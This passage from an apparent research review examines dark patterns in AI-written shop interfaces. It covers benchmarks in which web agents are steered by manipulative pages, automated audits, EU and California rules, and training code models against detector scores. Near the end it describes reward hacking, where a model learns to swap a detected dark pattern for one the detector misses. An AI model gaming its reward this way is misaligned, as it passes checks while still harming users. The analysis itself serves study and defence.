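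That experiment combined several patterns, so it can't show which of them worked. A second experiment, with 3,777 people, varied them separately. Half of the participants had to answer "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" Of those, 33.4% answered yes, which accepted the plan, but only half of the people who accepted knew they had. Price had little effect, although the first month was free and most participants expected to cancel. Raising the monthly fee from $8.99 to $38.99 lowered acceptance only from 19.8% to 17.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

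Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, measured the effects of cookie banners in everyday browsing. They had 563 Americans install a browser extension that displayed a randomly chosen banner on the websites they visited and passed their choice on to the site where it could. With the baseline banner, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time, rejected them 14% of the time and closed the banner 22% of the time. The other designs changed those rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

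| Design | Accept all | Reject all | Close banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden behind "Settings" | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept" listed first | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Accept" listed first, other options grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Accept" hidden behind "Settings" | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |

Hiding "reject" eliminated about two-thirds of rejections. Greying out the other options had no detectable effect beyond that of listing "accept" first.

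This matters for audits that count every dark pattern equally. In Chen and colleagues' AI-written components, colour psychology was about six times as common as obstruction. If the cookie results carry over to shops, colour psychology also influences people less than obstruction does. They may not carry over, because people see cookie banners constantly and most of these participants were happy to accept cookies anyway. A red sale banner might have more influence on an undecided shopper.

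### SusBench: people and agents on real shopping sites

*SusBench* compares how people and browser agents respond to the same dark patterns. Its researchers had a language model write 123 manipulative elements, checked them by hand and inserted them into 55 real websites, most of them shops. They then wrote 313 tasks, such as ordering a pizza, that would expose a user to one of these elements. Twenty-nine people each did 10 to 20 of the tasks, believing they were in a simulated shopping study, and 25 assumed the inserted elements were part of the sites.

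The table gives the share of encounters in which the dark pattern worked, calculated from the published avoidance rates:

| Dark pattern | People | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 82% | 85–92% |
| Preselection | 56% | 63–87% |
| Trick wording | 53% | 48–66% |
| Disguised advert | 40% | 16–55% |
| Confirmshaming | 15% | 3–17% |
| Pop-up advert | 14% | 0–35% |
| Fake social proof | 9% | 6–7% |
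| Forced action | 8% | 8–17% |
| False hierarchy | 0% | 0–5% |

Overall, the patterns worked on people 32.5% of the time and on the agents 32% to 38% of the time. Both were most susceptible to preselection, trick wording and hidden information, which work when the shopper overlooks or misreads something. Patterns that openly pressure the shopper mostly failed. Several participants said they dismiss pop-ups and offers by reflex, which helps against a guilt-inducing button but not a pre-ticked box.

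The 82% for hidden information probably overstates the effect. In the published example, a fee appears only if the shopper clicks on "See extra fee of the product", and anyone who never clicks is counted as having fallen for the design. Someone doing an assigned task in a simulated shop has little reason to click. *SusBench* has no neutral versions of its pages, so it can't show how many people would have overlooked a fee displayed normally.

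### DECEPTICON: a much wider gap

*DECEPTICON* reports that agents are far more susceptible to dark patterns than people are. Of its 700 tasks, 600 use websites written by Gemini models with deliberately added dark patterns, and 100 use saved copies of real sites. On the AI-written sites, the patterns steered the six main agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, with four agents above 70%, and steered the 200 human participants in 31%. On the real sites, the figures were 55% to 71% for agents and 33% for people.

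People were about equally susceptible in both benchmarks, but agents were roughly twice as susceptible in *DECEPTICON*. GPT-5 was tested in both, with different software operating the browser, and was manipulated 71% of the time in *DECEPTICON* and 32% in the other benchmark.

The results differ most on social proof, such as claims about how many other customers bought a product. In *DECEPTICON* it steered people 18% of the time and agents 60% to 94% of the time, whereas in *SusBench* it rarely worked on either. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The published *SusBench* example uses social proof to promote a free trial that the shopper hadn't asked for, so an agent that sticks to its instructions will decline. *DECEPTICON* includes tasks such as buying "the best Air Fryer", where an agent can mistake a sales message for evidence about quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash once closed a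 pop-up for one air fryer, then reasoned that the promotion "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product" and bought it.

Larger models were also more susceptible. As the Qwen2.5-VL model grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the rate at which it fell for dark patterns rose from 38.5% to 73.7%. But the smallest version completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so in at least about half of its attempts it neither finished the task nor fell for the dark pattern. Some of those attempts may never have reached the dark pattern. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* avoids this problem by counting only the attempts that reach the manipulation. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more also raised its rate, from 37.6% to 71.2%, while OpenAI's o3 showed no such trend.

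### Newer agents

More recent results suggest the opposite. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine online marketplaces in which each task has exactly one best product. They ran every task twice with the same products and prices, once with eight steering mechanisms on and once with all of them off. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time without steering and 17.3% with it.

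Newer models resisted steering better. At low reasoning effort in the steered version of one shop, GPT-5 never bought the best product, GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. At high effort, Sol bought it 90% of the time. But this resistance did not hold in a catalogue of 2,112 products, where Sol at high effort found the best one in 90% of attempts without steering and in none of 50 attempts with it.

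The mechanisms differed greatly in strength. Without steering, Sol at low effort bought the best product in the shop 100% of the time. Sponsored placement alone lowered this rate to 63%, biased ranking to 75%, and prices that rose later in the purchase to 83%. Each of the other five mechanisms, including scarcity messages and preselected extras, lowered it by 10 points or less. The benchmark scores which product the agent buys, so it may not count an unwanted extra bought along with that product.

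### Can agents stand in for users?

*SusBench* suggests that designers could use agents as simulated users to find manipulative designs before testing them on people. The agent tries to complete a task, and the designer checks whether it ends up with something it wasn't asked to get. An agent used as an auditor would look for dark patterns instead.

The evidence for the proposal is strongest for preselection, trick wording and hidden information, where agents failed about as often as people or more often. It is much weaker for social proof and urgency, which steered agents two to five times as often as people in *DECEPTICON*. The lack of significant differences between people and agents in *SusBench* is weak evidence that they behave alike, because people encountered each dark pattern only about 30 to 45 times, too few to rule out sizeable differences.

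For other patterns, the result depends on the input the agent receives. Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 7% of pop-up adverts when given the page code and a screenshot, but 35% with the screenshot alone, probably because the code revealed faint close buttons. It fell for 53% of disguised adverts with the code, but only 16% without it. People fell for 14% of pop-up adverts and 40% of disguised ones, so neither setup was a good substitute for human participants on both patterns.

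Agents can also make the same mistake as people for a different reason. People may misread a double negative because they only glance at it. One agent in *DECEPTICON* recognised a double negative as deceptive, worked out what it meant and still chose the wrong answer. Simpler wording might help both people and agents, but more time to read might help only people.

Which people an agent represents also matters. The *SusBench* participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with at most a high school diploma, but only from 17.8% to 22% among graduates. An agent that behaves like a young graduate would understate the harm to people with less education. It also won't become angry and leave, as some participants did.

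Any match between agents' and people's behavior may not last, because developers want agents that resist manipulation. The method in *Don't Click That* cut agents' susceptibility by 53.8%, which is useful in a shopping assistant but makes the agent a worse stand-in for a human shopper. Designers would have to compare each new model with people again and keep its reasoning effort fixed. If an agent sent to buy shoes also signs up for a membership, somebody should check the page, but a hurried person might sign up even when the agent doesn't.

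### A paired test

A paired test would measure the effect of an AI-written page directly. For example, a researcher could take the membership sign-up form that has no close button and make a second version that adds one, along with a plain "Continue without joining" option, and changes nothing else. The researcher randomly assigns each participant to one version and gives everyone the same goal, such as buying one pair of shoes for as little as possible. The researcher records how many join, how many abandon the purchase and how long they take, then asks participants what they think they agreed to.

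Similar experimental designs already exist for agents. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) pairs clean pages with misleading ones and keeps the task, available actions and scoring the same. For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), Ersoy, Lee and colleagues built test sites where researchers can switch each of 14 dark patterns on or off.

The difference in what people do between the two versions gives the size of the effect, which a pattern label can't provide. If a red button makes no difference to what people buy, its label matters less. The test can also reveal manipulation that no taxonomy lists, since it depends only on what people do. It also measures the effect of dark patterns in combination. Ersoy and colleagues found that some patterns had no effect on an agent individually but did when combined with others. In *CAVEAT*, by contrast, all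 eight mechanisms together lowered Sol's rate to 52%, a much smaller drop than the sum of their separate effects.

A change in behaviour doesn't by itself prove manipulation. The largest effect in Farronato and colleagues' experiment came from hiding "accept", a design that favours privacy. Most of the people it deterred closed the banner instead, which leaves tracking on at most American sites. Yet 52.2% of participants wrongly believed that closing a banner rejects cookies. The test therefore needs an assigned goal and a question about what people thought they had agreed to. These help distinguish people who were misled because they joined a membership without realising it from those who joined knowingly and may have been persuaded.

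The main obstacle is the cost of recruiting enough people. Detecting a rise from 11% to 26%, the effect of Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild version, takes about 100 people per version. Detecting a rise from 61% to 64%, about what the grey buttons achieved, takes roughly 3,800 per version if each person makes one choice. Even at 100 per version, testing all 1,080 components in Chen and colleagues' audit would take more than 200,000 trials. Agents could cheaply take the place of people in most of these trials, provided that researchers also test a random sample of the pairs on people and check that agents and people respond to the same changes.

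## Could an automated audit check an interface before release?

An automated audit could probably catch many manipulative designs before an interface is released, but a person would need to judge doubtful cases, and the audit could not certify that a page is free of them. Asking the model for a better page in the first place takes less effort, but it seems to help only a little and leaves many manipulative designs for an audit to find.

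### Asking the model for a fairer page

Chen and colleagues tested this in a second study with two models from their main audit, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote six types of shop component, from deal banners to search panels, with one of three new instructions in the prompt:

- Avoid any deceptive or manipulative design patterns.
- Follow six rules that paraphrase the strategies in the Gray ontology, such as not making an interaction harder than it needs to be.
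- Follow twelve rules based on human values, such as protecting privacy, ensuring informed consent and helping users feel calm and in control.

Each instruction produced 72 components. The table compares them with the matching components from the main audit. Gemini's baseline and usability counts are the totals minus DeepSeek's counts.

| Prompt | DeepSeek (of 36) | Gemini (of 36) | Share with a dark pattern |
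|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17 | 22 | 54.2% |
| Usability rules | 22 | 19 | 56.9% |
| "Avoid manipulative design" | 18 | 17 | 48.6% |
| Definitions | 17 | 16 | 45.8% |
| Human values | 17 | 11 | 38.9% |

The human-values prompt had the lowest rate, 15.3 percentage points below the baseline, but differences of this size between the five prompts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). When only that prompt and the baseline are compared, the data are consistent with anything from a tiny increase to a reduction of about 31 points. The whole improvement came from Gemini, whose count halved while DeepSeek's stayed the same. The usability rules show how noisy these samples are, since they lowered the rate by six points in the full audit and raised it by three here.

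The labels are also doubtful, because coders again read each model's explanation, and a model told to keep users calm is less likely to write that its red button creates urgency. But some changes were visible on the page: Chen and colleagues describe product cards with more neutral colours and a "View Details" button instead of "Buy Now".

The study recommends that model providers put such values into their default instructions. This would take very little effort, so it seems worth doing even on weak evidence. But 28 of the 72 components written with the best prompt still contained a dark pattern. The study also never combined the values with a sales goal, and models would often be given a sales goal that conflicts with the provider's default instructions.

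### Having a model repair the page

Another option is to let a model rewrite the page afterwards. In *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a page's code with the instruction "Make that less manipulative", then fed the result back for another round, up to ten times. They built the 26 test pages themselves. Five were fair, and the other 21 contained dark patterns such as countdown timers, trick questions and guilt-inducing decline buttons. They ran the process five times per page and rated every version against the original.

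The rewrites were best after three rounds. Later rounds brought little further improvement and broke more pages. The researchers also tested a longer prompt with 12 rules, which gave these results on the manipulative pages after three rounds:

| Result | Short prompt | With 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation fully removed | 45% | 72% |
| Partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| No real change | 13% | 5% |
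| Slightly worse | 2% | 1% |
| Much worse, broken or with invented facts | 16% | 3% |

With the short prompt, GPT-4o sometimes replaced one dark pattern with another. It would reword a guilt-inducing decline button and then grey the button out. It also invented a subscription that customers could cancel at any time, changed a product's size from XXL to XL, and reversed the meaning of a trick question so that users would agree to the opposite of what they wanted. It made fair pages worse in 56% of cases, so a developer who ran it on every page would damage many good ones.

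The 12 rules target these errors. Under them, the model must leave a page alone if it contains no manipulation, give equally important buttons the same design, and never remove buttons, change facts or grey out anything a user can click. With the rules, only one rewrite of a fair page was worse than the original. Some rewrites still promised that customers could cancel at any time. In one case GPT-4o reversed a trick question in the first round and never corrected it.

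The improvement from the rules is probably overstated. Schäfer and colleagues wrote the rules after studying the errors on these 26 pages and then tested them on the same pages. Two researchers agreed on the ratings for the short prompt, but only one rated the results with the rules. The test also covered only seven dark patterns, all of which the researchers expected a model could fix by editing a page. Editing the page can't fix a cancellation process that the company's server doesn't complete.

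Repair is also risky when the model doesn't know the facts. GPT-4o always removed countdown timers within two rounds, which is right if the deadline is fake, but if the sale really ends at midnight, customers lose useful information. If the rewrite adds a false promise of easy cancellation, it may do more harm than the design it replaced. A developer should treat the rewrite as a suggestion, read the list of changes that the longer prompt requires, and check the new page as carefully as the old one.

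### The steps of a pre-release check

A check could combine the kinds of detector described in earlier sections. Suppose that a model has written a small shop, including a membership sign-up form that opens over the page and has no close button:

1. A program opens each page in a browser at phone and desktop sizes, using test data, and saves the code and screenshots. It also triggers every pop-up in the code, so the sign-up form appears even though nobody has filled a cart.
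2. Fixed rules search the code for faults with a clear signature, such as a pre-ticked consent box, a countdown that restarts whenever the page loads, or a visitor count from a random number generator. One rule looks for overlays without a control to dismiss them, and the sign-up form fails it.
3. A model that reads screenshots answers narrow questions about appearance, for example whether "Decline" is less prominent than "Accept".
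4. A browser agent goes through the processes in which the shop has most to gain, much as the agent of Sun and colleagues did with privacy requests. It buys one item, joins, cancels and refuses cookies. At the sign-up form it tries the Escape key, the back button and a click outside the form, and records whether it can still pay without joining.
5. A person examines the cases where a detector is unsure or two detectors disagree.
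6. The system stores the evidence and the decision.

The developer could run the first three steps after every change, because rules cost almost nothing to run and a small model can check a thousand pages for a few cents. The agent is slower and much more expensive, so the developer might run it only before a release.

Comparing the results of two steps can reveal more than either does alone. If the code contains a link that a text reader can't find in the screenshot, the link is probably too faint or hidden in a collapsed section.

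The developer can also supply facts that no detector can get from the page. A stock figure should come from the stock database, a review from a real customer and a deadline from the actual end of the sale. The check could reject any of these claims without a source, which would catch the invented testimonials and stock levels that ChatGPT wrote for Krauß and colleagues' fictional sneaker shop. A developer could still connect the page to false data, but would have to do so deliberately.

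None of the studies discussed so far tested the full sequence, so its overall accuracy is unknown. The detectors' errors probably overlap, so combining them would help less than if their errors were independent, in which case two detectors that each miss a quarter of the dark patterns would together miss only about 6%. For example, Sun and colleagues' browser agent and the screenshot detector DPGuard both did badly on hidden information, so running one after the other would still miss many of the same dark patterns.

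### Who could run the check?

A model provider could reach the most pages, since one change to its system would affect everyone who uses the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that providers warn users who request high-risk components and give them a checklist for each type of component. For a deal banner, the checklist would cover countdowns, limited-time claims and missing prices. But a provider may see only a fragment of the site, and then it can't tell whether a cart without a remove button leads to a page that has one, or whether the "only 2 left" in a mock-up will later show real stock.

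A tool that builds whole applications is better able to audit them because it usually has all the code and a working preview. It could run every step, including the agent. Lin proposes building automatic guardrails into tools such as Cursor and v0. These would flag manipulative designs as the tool generates them and run "Ethical Unit Tests", which check, for instance, that leaving a service is as easy as joining it. Lin does not report a working version. A tool company would have a commercial reason to keep the warnings mild, because some of its customers want pages that sell as much as possible.

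The developer or site owner knows whether the interface's claims are true and what happens after a customer clicks, but is also most likely to benefit from a manipulative design. A check that they can switch off will help those who got a dark pattern by accident, as many users of coding models presumably do, but it won't stop anyone who wants one.

Automated accessibility checkers are the closest existing model for such an audit. They inspect a page for barriers to people with disabilities, such as images without a text description, and developers can run them in the browser or whenever the code changes. They apply a published standard with measurable criteria, such as a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. A "Decline" link with a contrast of 1.9 to 1 would fail, so these checkers already catch some manipulative design by accident. Lin's planned audit uses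 contrast limits of this kind as a warning sign.

If the designer darkened the link until its contrast was 4.6 to 1, it would pass, however large and bright the "Accept" button beside it was. Accessibility rules mostly apply to one element at a time, whereas manipulation often depends on how two elements compare or whether a claim is true, and no equally precise standard exists for either. Accessibility checkers can detect that an image has no description but can't reliably judge whether a description is good. A manipulation checker could divide its work the same way, giving definite results on pre-ticked boxes but only flagging emphasis and tone for a person to judge.

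### When should a warning stop a release?

The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a component contains a certain dark pattern, M the cost of releasing it unnoticed, F the cost of blocking a clean component, and R the cost of a review by a person. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

- release without review: p × M
- block without review: (1 − p) × F
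- send to a person: R

Human review has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that a component is manipulative, lies between R/M and 1 − R/F. Here M is the loss from a miss, F the loss from a false alarm, and R the loss from a review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M = 100, F = 20 and R = 2 for a hidden subscription fee. The developer should release the component if p is below 2%, block it if p is above 90%, and ask a person in between. For a red sale banner, M might be only 4. With F and R unchanged, review would then start at 50%, so the check would let many more doubtful banners through.

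This calculation needs accurate probabilities. About 90% of the components given a 90% probability should contain the pattern. A language model's stated confidence may be far off, so the developer would have to compare it with human labels on a sample of pages. The probability should also reflect the type of component, since the same warning is more likely to be false on a search panel than on a deal banner.

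A low threshold for flagging gives developers many false alarms to review. At the 94% specificity estimated earlier for Sun and colleagues' browser agent, checking 15 clean components for eight patterns each would produce about seven false alarms. A developer could tolerate seven before a major release, but not after every small edit. People who keep seeing false alarms tend to stop reading the alerts, and then they miss the problems that the check correctly flagged.

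False alarms burden the developer with delays and extra reviews, while most misses harm customers. A developer who considers only the harm to the company will therefore set M too low and release too many interfaces. Fines and complaints reduce this problem by making some misses harm the company too.

### Lin's proposed severity index

M should be higher for a hidden fee than for a nagging pop-up, but by how much? Lin proposes a Deception Severity Index, which borrows the idea of severity scores from cybersecurity. A reviewer assigns each confirmed dark pattern to a tier:

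| Tier | Kind of harm | Examples | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Cancelling is as easy as signing up | 0 |
| 1 | Mental effort | Nagging pop-ups, guilt-inducing wording | 1 |
| 2 | Lost time or privacy | Terms in faint text, forced registration | 3 |
| 3 | Financial or legal harm | An item slipped into the cart, a free trial that becomes paid without warning | 5 |

A tool's score is the number of dark patterns in each tier multiplied by the points for that tier, added together:

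DSI = Σ (frequency × points)

If a tool produced four guilt-inducing buttons, two forced registrations and one item slipped into the cart, its score would be 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 15. Lin wants to use the scores to rank interface-building tools but has not yet applied the index to any.

Weighting by harm makes sense, but the weights are based on judgement rather than measured effects. Lin places interface interference in tier 2 and mild social engineering in tier 1. If an auditor scored Chen and colleagues' main audit by strategy using these tiers, the 226 cases of colour psychology would contribute 678 points, compared with 260 for the 149 cases of social engineering and 37 of obstruction combined. In the cookie-banner experiment by Farronato and colleagues, however, grey buttons had almost no effect on people's choices, while hiding an option had a large one. Weights based on experiments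 like that would probably be quite different.

The total score is also a poor way to decide whether to release an interface. Five guilt-inducing buttons score the same as one item secretly added to the cart, and a large site will usually score higher than a small one of the same quality. The total works better for Lin's planned comparison, in which every tool produces the same number of designs. A developer could instead block any release with a tier 3 pattern, regardless of its total, and use the lower tiers to decide what to fix first.

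In Lin's planned audit, automatic rules would flag designs from their code and screenshots, and people would then review only the flagged ones. Reviewers could remove false alarms, but they would never see what the rules missed. A pre-release check could easily have the same limitation. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged pages as well would help estimate how many the rules missed.

### What regulators need from the record

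The interviews by Rossi and Parkin suggest that a clean audit report would need to contain much more than a list of pattern names to satisfy a regulator, because regulators have to show that a design breaks a specific law. Of the nine EU practitioners interviewed, three worked at consumer protection agencies, three at data protection agencies, and one each at a business, a policy-making organisation and a non-governmental organisation.

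Rossi and Parkin divide the practitioners' work into seven steps: preventing violations, collecting data on many sites, choosing which to pursue, gathering more information, establishing a violation, taking action and checking that the company has made the change. Automated tools mainly help with the early steps. Regulators can pursue only a small fraction of what they find, and one interviewee said they "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". A detector that finds thousands more suspicious pages doesn't increase the number of cases regulators can pursue.

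A pre-release check is preventive, which makes it attractive to regulators with few staff. Some interviewees described self-assessment tools and official guidance as ways to help companies comply before they have to redesign a live service. Regulators could also use such a check after an enforcement case. An interviewee from the non-governmental organisation worried that after a company removes a design, "maybe in one year they put back what they had before". Running the same check on every release would reveal whether the design had returned.

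If the record may become evidence, somebody else has to be able to retrace it. The practitioners collect time-stamped screenshots and recordings, and they want to know exactly how a tool reached its result. Rossi and Parkin found that most academic detectors don't record the time at which they collected their data, even though it would be simple to add. For a pre-ticked newsletter box, a useful record would contain the following:

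- the date, time, browser and version of the page
- a screenshot from before anyone clicked
- the line of code that ticks the box
- the version of the rule or model that flagged it
- the legal provision that the box may violate
- the name of the person who reviewed it, with the decision and the reason

Detectors built on a company's closed language model are harder to defend because the regulator can't inspect the model, and sending it confidential material may be unacceptable. The practitioners disagreed about how useful language models are. A data protection official was reluctant to trust their output without checking it. A consumer protection official was surprised that a model had found more possible dark patterns than the staff had, but didn't accept all of its findings. None of the interviewees thought an enforcement case could rest on automated tools alone.

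These views come from nine specialists, whom the researchers found through personal contacts and recommendations, so other agencies may have different needs. The interviews also concerned investigations of live services, where the regulator and the company are on opposite sides. In a voluntary check, the company holds the evidence. It may hesitate to keep a thorough record, because a record of its diligence would also show that somebody saw a warning and released the page anyway.

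### The rules in the EU and California

A pre-release check can cite a legal provision against a design only if one applies. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks. It also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection rules already cover. Article 25 therefore doesn't apply to an online shop that sells its own goods, but the consumer and data protection rules do, including the ban on pre-ticked consent boxes.

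The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced a proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would extend the prohibition on manipulative design to every trader with an online interface. It would ban designing, organising or operating an interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or is otherwise likely to significantly distort their economic behaviour. Because the test is the likely effect, a regulator would not have to prove intent. The ban also covers operating an interface, so a shop presumably couldn't defend itself by saying that a language model wrote the page.

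The proposal also lists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the ban would cover false claims that a product is almost sold out. The list suits automated checks far better than the general prohibition does, since a developer can write a separate test for each item. The tests would need regular updates, because the Commission could add to the list without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome that power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. They also point to Article 29, which would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the act's new digital fairness rules. A company could therefore pass every test and still break the law.

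The Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for certain infringements that affect much of the EU. For a large company, that would make a missed violation much more expensive. The act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions. If they adopt it as drafted, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes that as short for a law that would require companies across the EU to redesign their interfaces. The short deadline would give developers a strong reason to automate part of the work.

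California's rule is narrower. The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020 defines "dark pattern" and, as Chen and colleagues note, prohibits using dark patterns to obtain a user's consent. A cookie banner with a faint "Decline" link is much closer to what the Act prohibits than a sale banner with a fake countdown, even though a detector might flag both with equal confidence. The check would therefore need a separate table of legal provisions for each place where the shop has customers.

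## Could a detector's score be used to train code-generating models?

Training a code-generating model on a detector's score could probably teach it to avoid obvious manipulative designs, but it might also encourage designs that the detector misses. In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta and colleagues suggest using their small critic as a reward signal for models that write pages. They did not train such a model with it, and in their review of related work they cite nobody who has trained one to avoid dark patterns. The closest evidence comes from models trained to write accessible or attractive pages.

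*WebRenderBench* (2025) lists three common kinds of reward for interface code: resemblance to a target design, whether the code works, and human or AI ratings of qualities such as readability and beauty. None measures whether a page treats its users fairly.

### Rewards from an accessibility checker

In *A11YN*, Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 6,800 requests for web pages. The model wrote six versions of each page, and axe-core, a widely used accessibility checker, tested each one for errors. Every version started with 2.0 points and lost 0.1 to 0.4 points for each faulty element, depending on severity, with a minimum score of zero. Training used GRPO, the same method used to train the small critic.

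On 300 test requests based on real web pages, the inaccessibility rate (errors weighted by severity, divided by the number of elements on the page) fell from 0.38 to 0.15 after training. GPT-4.1 rated the pages' appearance at 3.6 out of 5 both before and after.

The improvement was uneven. Errors for content outside a labelled region of the page fell by 84%, and a programmer can fix these with a tag that sighted users never notice. Errors for poor colour contrast fell by only 40%, although the reward penalised them more heavily. Perhaps the model learned the easiest fixes first. If so, a model trained against a dark-pattern detector might learn to reword a guilt-inducing link long before it learns to make two buttons equally prominent.

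The reward also didn't measure whether the page did what the user had asked, so a nearly empty page without errors would have earned the full 2.0 points. The model didn't produce pages that empty, possibly because training also penalised it for drifting from its original behaviour. But the published figures suggest that its pages had between 2% and 14% fewer elements than before training. Rounding and a small inconsistency in the results prevent a closer estimate.

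Axe-core supplied both the reward and the test score, so the result doesn't show whether the pages improved in ways axe-core can't measure. Still, a reward for accessibility seems useful, because sites that do well on other measures may not be accessible. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, 80 of the 90 sites that coding agents built received full marks for function, but none was fully accessible.

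### Rewards for how a page looks

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a 72-billion-parameter language model as the judge. It scored three screenshots of each page, taken after loading, one second later and two seconds later. A page that failed to render received zero. During training, the share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% to about 80%.

On 300 test tasks, training with the judge's reward raised one model's average visual score from 21.6 to 24.9 out of 100. Adding the zero for failed pages raised it to 25.8, and also rejecting revisions that failed to improve a page raised it to 27.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different model from the training judge, gave these scores. In a separate comparison on 100 tasks, people preferred the trained model's page in 50 and the original model's in 20, so the improvement didn't just reflect the training judge's preferences. However, the screenshots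 come from a single visit, so they would not reveal a countdown that restarts on the next one.

*WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write whole websites. A site that failed to build received zero. Otherwise, GPT-4o gave the site up to 5 points for appearance, and the model could earn 0.1 if the site ran without errors and 0.1 for presenting its reasoning in the required format. Appearance therefore made up 5 of the 5.2 available points.

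The share of sites that rendered rose from 31% to 96%, and the average appearance score rose from 2.73 to 3.94, the highest of the 16 models compared. But the model passed only 29% of the interactive tests, such as clicking buttons and submitting forms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 3.90 on appearance, passed 58%. Some of that gap must reflect the trained model's small size, but its reward also depended mostly on appearance and barely measured whether interactive features worked.

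Training on this scale needs a cheap judge. Jiang and colleagues apparently scored about 100,000 websites over 400 training steps. Sun and colleagues' browser agent costs $0.52 per site, so using it to score that many would cost more than $50,000. A small critic like ProofJudge, which costs $0.04 per 1,000 pages, could score one page from each site for about $4.

### Could a reward for beauty favour manipulation?

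Jiang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to judge whether a page is uncluttered and modern, with an attractive visual hierarchy, but not whether it is manipulative. A bright "Subscribe" button beside a faint "No thanks" link creates a clear hierarchy, and leaving out the terms of a free trial reduces clutter. A reward for beauty could therefore favour manipulative emphasis. Chen and colleagues' usability rule about visibility had a similar effect on some sales banners.

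The judge might instead treat a faint link as a flaw. In the accessibility experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the appearance score, which used the same criteria, stayed at 3.6 while contrast errors fell by 40%. This is weak evidence that a faint link would have little effect on the score, since other things about the pages changed too.

Human ratings don't settle the question either. GPT-4o's scores correlated well with those of three web developers (r = 0.76), but the developers rated function and visual appeal, so they could like a lopsided pair of buttons for the same reason GPT-4o might.

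A researcher could test whether the reward would favour misdirection before training any model on it. GPT-4o would use the existing instructions to score matched pages that differ only in how visible the decline option is. If the pages with the less visible decline option scored higher on average, the reward would favour misdirection.

### Subtracting the detector's score

The simplest way to use a detector in training is to subtract its score from a measure of quality:

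reward = Q − λ × D

Q measures how well the page does its task, D is the detector's score for manipulation, and λ is the weight given to D. In an invented example, suppose Q and D both run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.5. A model writes two versions of a subscription page, both with a Q of 0.80. The first has a decline link reading "No thanks, I'd rather stay uninformed", and the detector scores it 0.90. The second has a bright "Subscribe" button beside a faint "No thanks" link. The detector is poor at recognising misdirection, so it scores this version 0.10.

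The rewards are 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.35 for the first page and 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.75 for the second. Training makes the second page more likely and the first less likely. The detector's average score improves, although the model has only replaced one dark pattern with another.

Now add a fair page and a page that leaves out the subscription offer altogether:

| Page | Q | D | Reward if λ = 0.5 | Reward if λ = 3 |
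|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-tripping decline link | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.35 | −1.90 |
| Bright "Subscribe", faint "No thanks" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Two equally clear options | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| No subscription offer | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a weight of 0.5, the average reward starts at about 0.60. The fair page's reward is higher, so training at first makes both it and the misdirection page more likely. Once the model has stopped writing the other two kinds of page, the average rises to 0.73. The fair page's reward is now below average, so training starts to make it less likely.

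Increasing the weight on the detector's score doesn't solve this problem. The detector gives the fair page and the misdirection page the same score, so the small difference in quality determines which ranks higher at any weight. If the weight is above 2, the page without a subscription offer ranks first, because the detector slightly penalizes even a fair offer.

The result depends on the quality score, Q, as much as on the detector. If the fair page scored 0.04 higher on Q, training would favour that page despite the detector's weakness. A pattern the detector misses is likely to spread when another part of the reward favours it, as a score for beauty or expected sales might.

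Leaving something out can also be manipulative. The critic built by Mehta and colleagues flags a fee in tiny, faint type. A model could avoid the flag by printing the fee clearly, but it could also remove the fee, which would be worse for the customer. The reward therefore needs a list of what each page must contain, such as the full price, a way to decline and a way to cancel. A page that lacks any of these could receive zero, as a page that fails to render does in *ReLook*. *InterWebCoder* (2026) trains a model with tests that run the page, and similar tests could check whether a form closes or a cancellation works.

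If training worked, the generator would produce more and more pages without violations. This critic was trained only on pages with at least one planted violation, so the reward would increasingly depend on its scores for a kind of page it was not trained on.

### Reward hacking and evolving penalties

Swapping a guilt-tripping link for a faint one is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so this can happen without any intention to cheat.

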